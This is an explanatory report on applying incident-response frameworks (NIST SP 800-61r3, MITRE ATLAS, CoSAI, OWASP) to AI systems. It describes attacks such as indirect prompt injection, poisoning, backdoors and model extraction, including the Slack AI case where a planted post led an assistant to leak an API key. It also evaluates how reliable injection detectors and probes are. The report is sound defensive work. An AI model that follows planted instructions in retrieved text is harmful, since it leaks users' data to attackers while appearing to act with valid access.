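# Incident-response frameworks for AI: NIST SP 800-61, MITRE ATLAS and AI incident taxonomies

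## What is an incident, and what parts of an AI system can it involve?

Incident response is the work an organisation does when a computer system is attacked or fails: detecting the problem, finding out what happened, limiting the damage, removing the cause and getting the system running again. Security teams developed this practice for servers, networks and office software, and now have to apply it to AI systems as well. These systems answer customers, search company files and send messages on their users' behalf. An attacker can sometimes make such a system act against its owner's interests just by placing a paragraph of text where the system will process it.

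Responders draw on three kinds of document. A response guide sets out what to do. One such guide is SP 800-61, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes information-security standards for federal bodies. A technique catalogue describes how attackers work, and ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an organisation that runs federally funded research centres. A taxonomy gives fixed categories for sorting incidents by cause, harm or response, and no single body owns the taxonomies in use.

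### From event to incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the April 2025 revision of the guide (SP 800-61r3), distinguishes incidents from events and adverse events. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update, so every question a user puts to a chatbot is an event, and so is every reply. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts as well as a break-in. The guide deals only with adverse cybersecurity events, which its glossary defines as events with a "potentially negative impact on cybersecurity". Because the impact need only be potential, a burst of strange prompts qualifies before anyone has shown that it did harm. Somebody then has to analyse it and decide whether an incident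 has occurred.

NIST relies for that decision on the definition in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, codified in section 3552 of title 44. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) gives two conditions joined by "or", so meeting either one is enough.

The jeopardy limb of the definition covers an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", whether the damage has already happened or is imminent. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, and the statute expressly includes personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. These properties apply easily to AI. Stealing a company's unpublished model breaches confidentiality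 because the model is proprietary information, tampering with training data breaches integrity, and flooding a chatbot with requests until it stops answering breaches availability. The limb fits badly when a chatbot confidently tells a customer something false, because nobody has altered a record or seen a secret, and the service is still running.

An incident can be "without lawful authority" even when an AI assistant uses only access it legitimately holds. For example, a stranger's email might get an assistant to forward what it finds in a mailbox that the user has allowed it to search. The jeopardy part of the definition still applies, because the stranger had no authority to obtain the contents. But the responder will find no sign of a break-in, because the logs will show a valid account doing things it was allowed to do.

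The violation part of the definition covers a breach, or the imminent threat of one, of law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable-use policies. It requires neither an attacker nor any loss of information, and what it covers depends heavily on an organisation's written policies. If company policy forbids staff to paste customer records into an outside chatbot, an employee who does so has caused an incident. At a company with no policy covering the case, the same act may count only if it breaks a law. Because "law" is unqualified, a literal reading would include a lending model that unlawfully discriminates, though few security teams would regard that as their business. NIST narrows the scope by confining the guide to cybersecurity events. All seven of Nelson and colleagues' sample incidents begin with an attacker, including cases of ransomware, phishing and stolen administrator credentials,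 and none involves an AI system. AI taxonomies use "incident" far more widely, and it is harder to say whether the violation part covers a model that misbehaves without being attacked.

### The parts of an AI system

A company's help-desk assistant, for example, is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training has adjusted. The weights depend on the training data, much of which developers collect from the open web. A responder cannot tell what the model learned from a given document by reading the weights.

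Most of what surrounds the model is easier to inspect. The system prompt contains the application designer's instructions, such as what tone to use or which subjects to avoid, and is placed before the user's input. The retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches for passages relevant to the user's question. The system then gives the model those passages along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Memory keeps material from earlier sessions, so something the model read last month can affect an answer today. Tools let the system act by sending email, running code or querying a database. An agent is a system that uses tools in a loop, with the result of each step included in the next prompt.

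An AI system also has the ordinary components of any online service. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, lists fourteen layers, from the user to the model, with networks, cloud infrastructure and login controls in between. The fault behind an "AI incident" may well lie in one of these ordinary components.

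NIST's advice on what to list in advance is still in draft. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes a draft inventory of "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data" together with their integrations and permissions. (An API is an interface that lets one program call another.) Permissions are easy to overlook and probably matter most in an emergency, because they limit what a hijacked assistant can reach.

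These parts rarely belong to one organisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on attacks against AI, observes that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. Usually, a provider supplies the model and a deployer runs a product built on it. A deployer that rents a model over the internet typically doesn't hold the weights or the training data, but it does write the system prompt, fill the retrieval store and connect the tools. A deployer that downloads a model with openly published weights also holds those weights, but usually not the training data.

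CoSAI divides the duties similarly. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness, built-in safeguards and infrastructure, while "consumers", a group that includes application developers, are responsible for prompts, filtering within the application and incident detection. So a deployer can rewrite a bad system prompt in minutes but may have to wait for the provider to correct a fault in the weights. Nelson and colleagues, writing about service providers in general, advise organisations to specify this division in a contract, including whether the provider may switch off a service to contain an incident. They add that a provider may notice an attack first because it can compare events across many customers.

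### Basic attack types

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's question and a retrieved web page all arrive as text, with no hard boundary between instructions to follow and data to process. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which words typed into a web form run as database commands. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, whereas in an indirect one, the attacker plants it in a document, email or web page that the model will read later. The victim of an indirect injection is often the system's legitimate user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an indirect case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, where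 a single crafted email could leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything.

Poisoning corrupts the material that a system learns from or consults. For example, some publishers distribute training datasets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can replace the pages before a developer downloads them. Vassilev and colleagues tie poisoning to the training stage in their glossary, but they also use "knowledge base poisoning" for slipping a document into a retrieval store, and CoSAI applies the word to an agent's memory as well. The clean-up depends on what was poisoned, because a responder can delete a bad document from a retrieval store, whereas a bad training example has already changed the model's weights.

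A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. CoSAI's example is a secret phrase that makes an AI classifier pass harmful content as safe. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning training data, or can publish a ready-made model that already contains one. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and additional safety training.

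Model extraction means working out a model's design or parameters by sending it queries and studying the answers. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, attackers cannot make an exact copy, so they aim for a substitute that performs about as well. But they can recover parts of even commercial models. One team used queries alone to deduce the internal dimensions of production language models and the contents of one layer. Extraction is awkward for responders because each query can look like normal use on its own.

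Training-data leakage occurs when a model reproduces material it memorised during training. A model given the opening of a passage may complete it with the original text, including any phone numbers or email addresses. Researchers have recovered fragments of New York Times articles by giving a model one sentence to continue. Responders need to check such output before notifying the people it names, because a model can attach a real address to the wrong person.

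All of these attacks require an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design flaws that cause failures in normal use, such as inaccuracy, so their vocabulary is of limited help when a system fails without being attacked.

### One leak, three answers

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, answers questions by searching the messages and files that the user is allowed to see. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how an attacker could abuse this by posting in a public channel to obtain secrets from a private channel they had never joined. In the example that Willison (2024) retells in *20th August 2024*, the secret is an API key, which works as a password between programs. The attacker's post enters the retrieval store with everything else. When a user with access to the key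 asks a question that brings up the post, the model follows the instructions in it and displays a link. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack. This was a demonstration rather than a known theft, so in NIST's terms it revealed a vulnerability. If a real attacker had planted such a post, it would have been an incident under the part of NIST's definition that covers jeopardy.

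A responder would turn to ATLAS for an account of how the attack worked. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both are organised into tactics, which are what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and techniques, which are the methods used to achieve it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) justify the separate catalogue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* by noting that conventional security models remain essential but miss some of the routes that AI opens up. The 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. ATLAS includes the Slack demonstration, whose central technique is indirect prompt injection, as a case study, and the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* breaks it into eight steps.

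A taxonomy classifies the same leak by the kind of failure or harm. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property the attacker violates, which in this case is privacy. CoSAI sorts by both attack route and area of impact, and the leak fits two of its categories, "indirect prompt injection" under deployment incidents and "data leakage" under data incidents. Two analysts could classify the leak differently and both be right, which is a reason to distrust counts based on such labels.

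Knowing either the technique or the harm in an incident is not enough to determine the other. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because planted text can make a system stall, falsify a summary or leak a file. CoSAI's example of data leakage is hackers gaining access to medical records used to train a model, which need not involve a prompt.

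SP 800-61r3 gives the responder practical guidance that neither label provides, arranged under the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and it counts removing entry points as eradication and changing passwords as part of recovery. This wording is general, so the responder has to apply it to the specific incident. Here that would mean keeping the assistant away from the poisoned channel, deleting the post and any copy in the retrieval store, replacing the key, and searching the logs for other users whose questions brought up the same text. The company whose key leaked could do only some of this itself. It could delete the post and issue a new key, but only Slack could change how the assistant handles retrieved text or whether it displays links.

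## What does NIST SP 800-61 say, and who has adapted it to AI?

NIST deliberately left most of the steps for responding to an incident out of SP 800-61r3. The revision it replaced, from August 2012, was closer to a manual, as its title, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, suggests. NIST released a draft of the new text on 3 April 2024 and the final version on 3 April 2025. NIST writes such guidance under a law about federal agencies, but Nelson and colleagues intend this guide for most organisations, whatever their size or sector, and companies can use it voluntarily.

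### From four phases to six Functions

The 2012 revision divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, in which the team worked out what to improve. Those improvements then fed back into preparation.

Nelson and colleagues argue that this cycle suited its time. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare, most were narrow in scope, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so an organisation could leave the job to a separate team that worked only when something happened. Incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so it no longer makes sense to leave the lessons until the end. If a retailer discovers that its help-desk assistant follows instructions hidden in customers' messages, the people running its other assistants need to know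 that day, even if the investigation takes months.

The 2025 revision therefore uses the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing cybersecurity risk. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it, and Protect covers safeguards. Nelson and colleagues treat these three as preparation, but note that their purposes are much broader than incident response. The response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. Lessons from all six Functions go into Improvement, a category within Identify, whenever someone learns them.

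NIST relates the old phases to the new Functions like this:

| 2012 phase | CSF 2.0 Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern; Identify (all categories); Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond; Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Containment and recovery, which used to share a phase, now belong to different Functions. The separation is useful for AI systems, because a deployer may be able to switch off a faulty assistant in minutes but need weeks to restore a sound model. Post-incident activity is no longer a separate phase. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best, so a team can still follow the 2012 phases.

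Nelson and colleagues removed the steps for a reason separate from the new model. They say the details of incident response change so often, and vary so much between technologies and organisations, that it is "no longer feasible" to maintain them in one static document. NIST moved most of the links to further resources onto a project website, which it can update without issuing a new revision. Readers who want example playbooks have to go to a 2021 set from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the US government's civilian networks. NIST's reason for removing the steps is fair, because the two revisions are nearly thirteen years apart, and detailed instructions updated that rarely would be of little use to anyone running AI agents.

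### How to read the profile

NIST calls SP 800-61r3 a Community Profile, which is a version of the CSF with priorities and advice for a shared purpose, here incident response. Tables fill 25 of its 40 numbered pages. Each row lists an outcome that an organisation should achieve, with a code. In RS.MI-01, for example, RS stands for Respond, MI for the category Incident Mitigation, and 01 for the outcome "Incidents are contained".

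Every row also has a priority. High means the activity is a core part of incident response for most organisations, Medium means it directly supports incident response, and Low means it does so indirectly. A Low activity may still be essential to security. For instance, managing the list of suppliers is Low because it isn't part of responding to an incident.

The last column contains the advice. R marks a recommendation, which the organisation should follow, C marks a consideration, which it should think about following, and N marks a note with background information. Adding the label to the row's code gives each item its own identifier. For example, GV.OC-03.R1, the first recommendation in the row on legal and contractual requirements, is that organisations should include their duties to notify people of incidents and report data breaches. Advice attached to a Function or category also applies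 to the rows beneath it, so someone looking up containment in RS.MI-01 also has to read the entry for RS.MI, where Nelson and colleagues discuss how long a containment measure should last.

The priorities are of limited help. In the table for Govern, Identify and Protect, only eight rows are High, including those for the incident response policy, exercises and backups. In the table for Detect, Respond and Recover, every row is High, so a responder can't use the ratings to choose between preserving evidence and updating the public. Log records are rated only Medium, even though the accompanying note calls their information vital to detection, response and recovery. Nelson and colleagues encourage organisations to adjust the priorities, and anyone running an AI assistant would be wise to raise the one for logs, because without a record of what the assistant read and did, there may be nothing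 to investigate.

### Six rows applied to an AI assistant

Suppose a retailer's help-desk assistant, which can search order records and send email, starts sending customers' order histories to an address nobody recognises. Six of the rows cover what the retailer does, from declaring an incident to putting the assistant back into service.

DE.AE-08 covers declaring an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying the organisation's incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, while allowing for known false positives. Including assumed characteristics lets the retailer declare an incident before anyone knows why the emails went out. But the retailer has to write the criteria itself. If they mention only malware and stolen passwords, emails from an authorised assistant may not meet them, and staff will lose time arguing about whether they have an incident.

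RS.MA-03 is about sorting and ranking incidents. Nelson and colleagues suggest categorising them by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service. The retailer has a data breach, and that label will help it work out whom to notify, but not whether the cause is a planted document, a badly written system prompt or a tampered model. The retailer then decides how urgently to respond, based on the incident's scope, its likely impact, how time-critical it is and what resources are available.

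Under the same row, the retailer would choose a strategy by weighing quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Disabling the assistant's email tool would protect customers at once but end the chance to see what triggers the behaviour. Nelson and colleagues accept that some organisations let an attacker continue in a controlled environment to gather evidence, but they warn that the delay can be dangerous and want the team to consult its legal department first. Because customers' data is leaving the company, the retailer should disable the tool.

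Under RS.AN-03, the team works out the sequence of events, which assets each event involved, and the underlying or systemic causes. For the retailer, the events would include each document the assistant retrieved and each email it sent. One systemic cause is presumably that the assistant could write to any email address. Nelson and colleagues also recommend trying to determine which vulnerabilities and attackers were involved. If an employee's careless edit to the system prompt caused the emails, there is no attacker to identify, but the rest of RS.AN-03 still applies.

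RS.MI-01 covers containment. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions and perhaps authorising outside providers to take others, as long as the organisation's own staff can also act manually. Their automated examples are quarantining malware, moving an infected computer to an isolated network and halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). None of these quite matches disabling one tool while leaving the assistant able to answer questions. Their advice on duration fits the assistant better. A team should know whether a measure is an emergency workaround to remove within hours, a fix for a couple of weeks or a permanent solution. Disabling the email tool might begin as a workaround and become permanent if the retailer can't find a safe way to restore it.

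RS.MI-02 covers eradication, which includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and "identifying and mitigating all exploited vulnerabilities". The retailer can delete a planted document once it finds it, and should also check any other assistant that reads the same files, since NIST recommends identifying every affected service. The model's vulnerability to prompt injection is harder to deal with. The retailer can't redesign the model to keep instructions apart from data, but it can mitigate the weakness by restricting what the assistant can reach and whom it can write to. NIST allows this by using "mitigating" rather than "removing", so the retailer may finish eradication with the original flaw still in place.

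The last row, RC.RP-05, covers the return to service and gives AI responders the least help of the six. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored assets for indicators of compromise, fixing the root causes before production use, and verifying that the restoration was correct and adequate. Their glossary defines indicators of compromise as technical artefacts or observable signs of an attack. A file that matches known malware is a typical example, but a compromised language model may show no such sign. Comparing the restored weights with a stored copy will show whether they have changed since the copy was made, but if an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the stored copy contains it too. It is also unclear what a "correct" restoration means for a system that can answer the same question differently each time.

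### One mention of AI

AI appears once in SP 800-61r3, in GV.RM-03.R1. There, Nelson and colleagues recommend that decisions about incidents take account of the organisation's other risks, such as privacy, operational, safety, reputational and AI risks. The guide does not specifically address attacks on AI systems.

This was probably deliberate. Nelson and colleagues describe their advice as "not comprehensive" and warn that the technologies they mention may become outdated. They don't provide a procedure for ransomware either, although it is one of their examples. Much of the general wording already applies to AI. For instance, the monitoring recommendations cover software, the data it uses as it runs and the activities of outside service providers, so they apply to both an AI assistant and the rented model behind it. Nelson and colleagues also explain that NIST and others can write Community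 Profiles for a particular technology. NIST had already begun work on one for AI, publishing a concept paper in February 2025, two months before it finished SP 800-61r3.

Others will reasonably see a gap. People who write incident criteria tend to start from the examples they are given, and all of NIST's examples come from conventional computing. The advice on recovery (restore from clean backups, install patches, change passwords) assumes that the organisation can tell a clean copy from a bad one. The list of roles includes incident handlers, lawyers, press officers and building managers, but nobody whose job is to know how a model normally behaves. "Technology professionals" could cover such a person, but an organisation could follow every recommendation in the guide and still discover during its first AI incident that none of its staff have that knowledge.

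The absence of AI procedures is easy to defend, since NIST removed the procedures for everything else. It is harder to defend the absence of AI examples from the four incident types in RS.MA-03. Adding "prompt injection" or "model tampering" would have taken a few words, and there is no obvious reason why either would become outdated sooner than "ransomware".

### Who has filled in the detail

Two US government bodies and two industry groups have published guidance that supplies some of what is missing. CISA produced an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, and NIST has a draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The industry publications are the CoSAI framework and the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses.

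| Guide | Date | Intended readers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's collaboration playbook | January 2025 | AI providers, developers and adopters | Published |
| OWASP's guide | July 2025 | Security practitioners with no deep knowledge of generative AI | Version 1.0 |
| CoSAI's framework | October 2025 | Security leaders, engineers, responders, compliance staff and project leads | Version 1.0, with the governing board's approval |
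| Megas and colleagues' profile for NIST | December 2025 | Cybersecurity and AI professionals | Preliminary draft |

CISA's playbook has the narrowest purpose, which is to explain how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA and one another. CISA developed it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, and published it three months before SP 800-61r3. In NIST's scheme, it would fall mostly under RS.CO-03, which covers sharing information with people inside and outside the organisation. A responder would use it to decide what to share, and would need another guide for the rest of the work.

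The OWASP guide began when members of OWASP's generative AI project realised that they would probably have to handle generative AI incidents and found little public guidance. OWASP presents the guide as a complement to existing processes and concentrates on what is specific to generative AI. Its structure follows NIST's 2012 phases, which NIST had replaced less than four months before the guide appeared. A long section on preparation comes first, followed by separate chapters on attacks against an AI system itself, against its supply chain and against the outside company that provides the model. Each chapter covers detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, and then post-incident activity.

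OWASP's chapter on model providers is a useful addition because Nelson and colleagues discuss service providers only in general terms. A company that deploys a rented model depends on one provider for the part of the system the deployer understands least. OWASP also adds a severity matrix, advice on inventorying AI systems and an appendix on the roles an AI response team needs.

OWASP considers the definition of an incident in NIST SP 800-61 too narrow, because an AI system can cause harm through its own behaviour with no attacker involved. It cites the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Its own definition covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". The criticism is not entirely fair, because OWASP's quotation of NIST's definition omits violations of law, the part that extends furthest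 beyond hacking. OWASP's guide also doesn't cover the full range of its own definition. Its three event-specific chapters are all about attacks, so it has no chapter on handling an incident like Air Canada's.

CoSAI works from the 2025 revision and likewise leaves ordinary incident response to NIST. Its quick-start table lists what each Function might involve for an AI system. Governing includes deciding who may put new model weights into production. Identifying assets means keeping inventories of datasets, prompts and models as well as the usual software. A team responding to an incident might replace the model with a safe earlier snapshot. A team recovering from one might retrain from a trusted baseline, then test the result against performance and fairness thresholds before relaunch. The thresholds provide a way to judge whether a restored model is good enough, which RC.RP-05 lacks, but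 somebody still has to set them, and a model that meets them could still contain a backdoor.

Some of the table is less convincing. Under Protect, CoSAI recommends watermarking to deter prompt injection, but a watermark identifies text or images a model has produced, and it is hard to see how that would stop the model from following a planted instruction.

The framework is also inconsistent about phases. The quick-start table follows the six Functions, the detailed workflow uses the four phases of 2012, and the executive summary has five phases because it separates containment from eradication and recovery. NIST allows any life cycle, so this is forgivable, but a company adopting the framework should choose one of the three for its own plan. Otherwise, two teams that define "recovery" differently could each think the other is checking the model.

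CoSAI is more specific than NIST about who does what. Nelson and colleagues only tell each organisation to record in its policy who may disconnect or shut down technology. CoSAI offers a sample chart in which an AI engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, legal and compliance staff give advice, and the communications team is kept informed. The engineer also has a part in declaring the incident. This partly solves the problem of having nobody to ask. The framework also includes six sample playbooks for attacks such as training-data poisoning and prompt injection, which restore some of the step-by-step material that NIST stopped trying to maintain.

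The Cyber AI Profile is the document most closely related to SP 800-61r3. Both are profiles of CSF 2.0 and use its outcomes, so readers can compare NIST's general advice on containment with its AI advice on the same outcome. Megas and colleagues don't intend their profile to replace existing frameworks. Its scope is much wider than incident response, covering the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attackers who use AI. Only about 22 of the draft's roughly 72 pages of tables are for Detect, Respond and Recover.

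The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026. According to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, themes at a workshop that month included the need for consistent AI terminology, the profile's stability over time and ideas for more specific guidance, such as use cases. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. "SI" stands for super intelligence. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term in place of AI, as reported by Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Searches for NIST's recent work on AI incidents therefore need to cover both names.

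### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for the government's own response guidance, the CISA playbooks, to take account of AI systems and to require agencies' chief information security officers to consult their chief AI officers. Nelson and colleagues refer readers to the same playbooks for examples, so a revision would also matter to many organisations outside government. The plan also tasked NIST with working with industry to include AI in response standards and frameworks.

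At NIST, the plan led to a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the workshop report, lists updating SP 800-61 among the key areas for future work. This somewhat supports the view that the 2025 text has a gap, although the listing is not a commitment and the bulletin gives no date. NIST also plans to explore resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

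The workshop covered more than SP 800-61r3 does, including harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks on AI systems. If NIST wants its guidance to cover all of these, it will have to extend SP 800-61 beyond cybersecurity events or cover failures without an attacker in a separate document. With two documents, a company would need to know which one applies before it knows what went wrong.

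## How is an incident in an AI system detected and investigated?

Ordinary security monitoring can miss an attack on an AI assistant. SP 800-61r3 recommends that organisations monitor their networks, premises, staff activity, outside service providers, hardware and software. For hardware and software, that means looking for malware, suspicious logins, missing patches, data leaving by email or file sharing, and configurations that differ from an approved baseline.

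Suppose a retailer's help-desk assistant emailed order histories to a stranger because a product review it retrieved while answering a customer contained hidden instructions. The customer's question was valid and arrived over the same encrypted connection as any other. The assistant used only the access it already had, nobody changed a configuration, and no malware ran. Monitoring outgoing email offers the best chance of catching the theft, but a help desk writes to new addresses all day, so the email may not stand out.

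Nelson and colleagues also recommend looking for "deviations from expected activity", which would cover this attack if someone had defined what to expect from the assistant, but that is hard to do. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that defects in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms, whereas attacks on language models often cause failures that depend on context. An email containing an order history is normal if it goes to the customer who placed the order. To recognise an email that results from an attack, a responder needs to know what the customer asked, what the assistant read and what it did next.

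### What to record

CoSAI lists twelve fields to log when an AI system handles a request. Two of them, the time and the user's identity, are familiar from other systems. The table groups the other ten. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, typically a word or part of one.)

| Field | What it can help a responder find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Injected instructions, attempts to extract data | Contains whatever private material users type |
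| Output text | Leaked secrets, harmful or false statements | A damaging answer can look ordinary |
| Model name and version | An unauthorised or unexpected change of model | Only as reliable as the label the provider supplies |
| Retrieved documents | Poisoned documents, access to restricted files | A document may change after the assistant reads it |
| Tool calls | Emails sent, records read, code run | An authorised call can still serve an attacker |
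| Session and trace identifiers | Which events belong together across services | Useless if one service fails to pass them on |
| Token use and response time | Bulk copying of a model, attempts to overload it | A one-paragraph injection barely changes either |
| Confidence score | Output the model was unsure about | A poor guide to whether the output is true or safe |
| Drift measures | Gradual changes in inputs or outputs | One attack on one customer will not show up |

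For the retailer, the retrieved documents and tool calls matter most. The session identifier connects them, so the responder can see that the assistant retrieved the review in response to a particular question and sent the email straight afterwards. Zhang and colleagues would also record each document's source, its rank in the search results and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the document's current hash differs from the logged one, somebody has changed the document since. They also recommend checking the format of what tools return, because a field meant to hold "true" or "false" should not contain a sentence.

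The list of log fields omits the system prompt. This looks like an oversight, because CoSAI calls elsewhere in its framework for a version history of system prompts and says investigators must be able to retrieve them. A team that builds its log from this list should add the field, or it may be unable to tell an attack from a colleague's bad edit to the prompt.

The confidence score is the weakest field. CoSAI suggests that a very low score could indicate adversarial influence and that an unusually high one on manipulated input could indicate evasion, so neither a low nor a high score rules out an attack. With a language model, the obvious basis for a score is the probability the model assigns to each token. But that probability depends on all the text the model has received, including any planted instructions. An assistant that is following a planted instruction to write to a certain address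 may assign a high probability to every token of that address.

Token probabilities can also change when the same prompt is run again. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran identical prompts repeatedly on four openly available models, changing only the other prompts that the chip was processing at the same time. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly. An alert set to trigger below 0.5 could therefore trigger on one run but not on the next.

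### How well automatic detectors work

Nobody can read every prompt and document, so many teams use a detector, a small model that screens text for injected instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs, which make up most of what agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a model, to produce outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an established collection of injected emails, tables and coding questions.

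The table lists four of the detectors to show how much the results varied. The last three columns give the share of attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
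| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which misses nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. At its default setting, PIGuard also flags the message "Password updated." as an injection and would interrupt about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Liu attributes the mismatch to training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, while Horizon-Labs' detector learned from material resembling an agent's inputs. The retailer should therefore test any detector on its own assistant's tool outputs before relying on it. Even the good results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker can keep rewording one until it gets through.

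Monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text have a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that such probes can pass the standard evaluation by tracking how far a conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. It recommends training the probes on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text that resembles an attack.

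Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alerts can also be false. If the retailer's assistant makes 100,000 tool calls a day and ten of them return planted instructions, a detector that catches eight of the ten will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 126 will be real.

### When a bad output becomes an incident

Language models make mistakes every day, so a team that declares an incident for each one will soon stop taking the declarations seriously. NIST SP 800-61r3 leaves the criteria for declaring an incident to each organisation. CoSAI asks for clear alert thresholds and a calibrated baseline but gives no numbers.

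A sensible policy would treat some events as incidents the first time they happen. For the retailer, these might include showing one customer another customer's data or sending an email that has nothing to do with the request.

Other errors should trigger an incident only when they become unusually common. Suppose staff check 1,000 answers a day and normally find about 20 wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. A day with 24 wrong answers is unremarkable, but one with 35 is more than three standard deviations above normal and needs an explanation. Errors with something in common deserve attention sooner, since five wrong answers based on the same document are more suspicious than ten unrelated ones. An error rate can't replace the first kind of criterion, because an attack on a single customer wouldn't noticeably change it.

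Staff must then decide which incident to handle first. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how critical the asset is, the effect on operations and data, how far the activity has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and how easily the organisation can recover. These factors would rank an assistant compromised by prompt injection well above another if the first can send email and the second can only answer questions. Nelson and colleagues also want outsiders to have a way to report incidents, which is especially useful for an AI product because the customer who receives a strange answer may be the only person who has seen it.

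### Collecting evidence and tracing the cause

Some evidence about an AI system disappears within seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the AI chip's memory go first, followed by the context window, the full text given to the model for one request. Unless the application saves that text, it is usually lost when the request ends. Logs and retrieval stores last longer, although a store changes whenever somebody edits a document. Model weights and training data last longest. An investigator should first collect the shortest-lived evidence within reach. For the retailer, that means exporting logs and copying the retrieval store before anyone deletes the suspicious review.

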